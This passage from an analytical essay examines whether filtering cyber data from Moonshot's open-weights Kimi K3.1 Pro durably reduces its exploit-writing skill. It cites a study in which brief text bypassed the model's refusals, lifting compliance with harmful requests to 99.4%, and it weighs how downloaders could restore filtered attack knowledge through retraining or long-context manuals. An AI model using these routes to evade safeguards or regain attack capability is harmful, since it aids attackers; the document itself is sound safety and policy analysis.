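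This gives about 54% for the unfiltered version and 43% for the released one, a loss of about a fifth. By the same formula, the released model would solve 89% of the tasks with four attempts and 94% with five, so an attacker could make up for the filtering with one or two more attempts. Some tasks are probably beyond the model however often it tries, so extra attempts would help less than calculated here.

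The drop may also be partly chance. The accounts of the benchmark don't give the number of tasks. The smallest number that fits both percentages is 21, with 19 solved by one version and 17 by the other, and the next is 42, with 38 and 34 solved. With 42 tasks, even if the released model lost four tasks and gained none, four changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight. A total of 200 tasks also fits the percentages, and would make chance an unlikely explanation.

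Moonshot made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show whether the mid-training data or the reinforcement learning tasks mattered more. Testing two more versions, each with only one of the changes, would separate their effects.

K3.1 Pro is still better at this work than K3. The Indian Express also reports that nobody had independently verified the results. The filtering made K3.1 Pro less dangerous than it would otherwise have been, but people can now download a Kimi model that is better at hacking than those available in July. It is hard to estimate how much better. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench and K3.1 Pro achieved it on 81% of Moonshot's tasks, but the two tests involve different software, and Moonshot's gives the model a hint and three attempts.

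Now that the weights are public, UK AISI and CAISI could run K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench and compare its score with K3's 32.2%. They can't check the effect of the filtering in the same way because Moonshot has not published the unfiltered version. Publishing it would defeat the purpose of the filtering, but Moonshot could give a testing body confidential access.

### Whether missing knowledge is harder to restore

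The case for filtering depends more on how long the drop in cyber skill lasts after someone downloads the model than on how large it is. In November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% once they had bypassed its safeguards. When refusals fail like this, the main protection left is the limits of the model's skill.

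A downloader who removes a model's refusals regains access to skills it still has, and retraining it to answer some harmful requests tends to make it more willing to answer others. Adding missing knowledge generalizes less. Teaching the model a technique for attacking browsers does not teach it how to attack the Linux kernel, so a downloader who wants it to do both has to find or write good examples for each.

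In a long attack, even a small gap in knowledge can also greatly reduce the success rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an exploit takes five steps and a model succeeds at each one 90% of the time, so it completes the exploit in 59% of attempts (0.9⁵). If filtering removes the technique for one step and success at that step drops to 10%, the overall rate falls below 7%. If the model can work out most of what it missed, and success at each step drops only to 85%, the overall rate is still 44%. Moonshot's result looks much more like the second case.

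The likely reason is that exploit writing overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A model that can read unfamiliar code, find out why it crashes and test a fix already has much of what it needs to write exploits, and Moonshot deliberately kept that training. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns of a related problem with distillation, in which a model trained on many of another model's harmless coding answers may pick up skills that also work for attacks. If so, a downloader could restore some of K3.1 Pro's lost ability with training material that never mentions hacking.

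K3 itself may offer some evidence that missing data can leave a large gap. It did well on general benchmarks but badly on exploits. The Decoder suggests this could be because Moonshot trained K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable model, as Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had alleged. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for attacks, so a dataset built from its models' answers would contain few examples of advanced attacks.

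This theory rests on an allegation, and filters on hacking can't explain why K3 also lagged far behind in mathematics, as The Decoder reports. K3 may have been weaker on hard problems in general than its benchmark scores suggested. Even if the theory is right, the gap would not have lasted long, since Moonshot saw exploit skill rise steadily once it increased K3.1 Pro's post-training.

A user may not need to retrain the model to make up for the filtered data. K3.1 Pro can take in a million tokens at once, enough for several long manuals, and it can use search tools, so a user can supply the missing description of a technique for a particular task. This is slower than having the knowledge in the weights, and the user has to know what to look for, which should stop more beginners than experts.

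A model's size can make it hard to retrain, whether to remove refusals or restore missing knowledge. At roughly half a byte per parameter, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a personal computer can run. This protection weakens as hardware improves, and a well-funded group can already rent the necessary machines.

Moonshot has not reported how much retraining it would take to bring the released model back from 81.0% to 90.5%. If a few hours on public exploit reports were enough, the filtering would be little more durable than a refusal. Even a modest reduction would be worthwhile if reversing it took millions of dollars and scarce data. The reduction would still not hinder some crimes, such as making the phishing page from the earlier examples, which needs only ordinary web design skills that Moonshot has good reason to keep teaching.

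### Moonshot's limit on open releases

Moonshot also says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This comes closer to a risk threshold than anything in the December 2024 commitments.

But the limit is relative, so it rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. It may also prevent few releases. The Decoder reports that UK AISI had earlier put open models four to seven months behind closed ones, so most open models would have met a three-month test without filtering. K3.1 Pro may be one of the few close enough for the limit to matter. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* puts it only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark.

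Using closed models as the yardstick has another problem. Their developers filter requests and can cut off users, so the public can't make full use of the models' hacking skill. An open model with slightly less skill could still give many people their first unsupervised access to it. Moonshot's licence doesn't appear to reduce this risk, since the two conditions that Metro Libre lists concern large companies that sell access to the model and popular products that must display its name.

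Moonshot argues for release on the grounds that defenders need these tools too. Many organisations run old software that nobody has ever checked for vulnerabilities, and a model they can run themselves would let them check it cheaply without sending their code to another company. Moonshot also argues that such capabilities should spread gradually. Both arguments have some merit, but defenders benefit only if they fix the vulnerabilities they find before attackers exploit them, and the organisations with the oldest software are often slow to do so. UK AISI is more cautious and, according to The Decoder, warns that open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".
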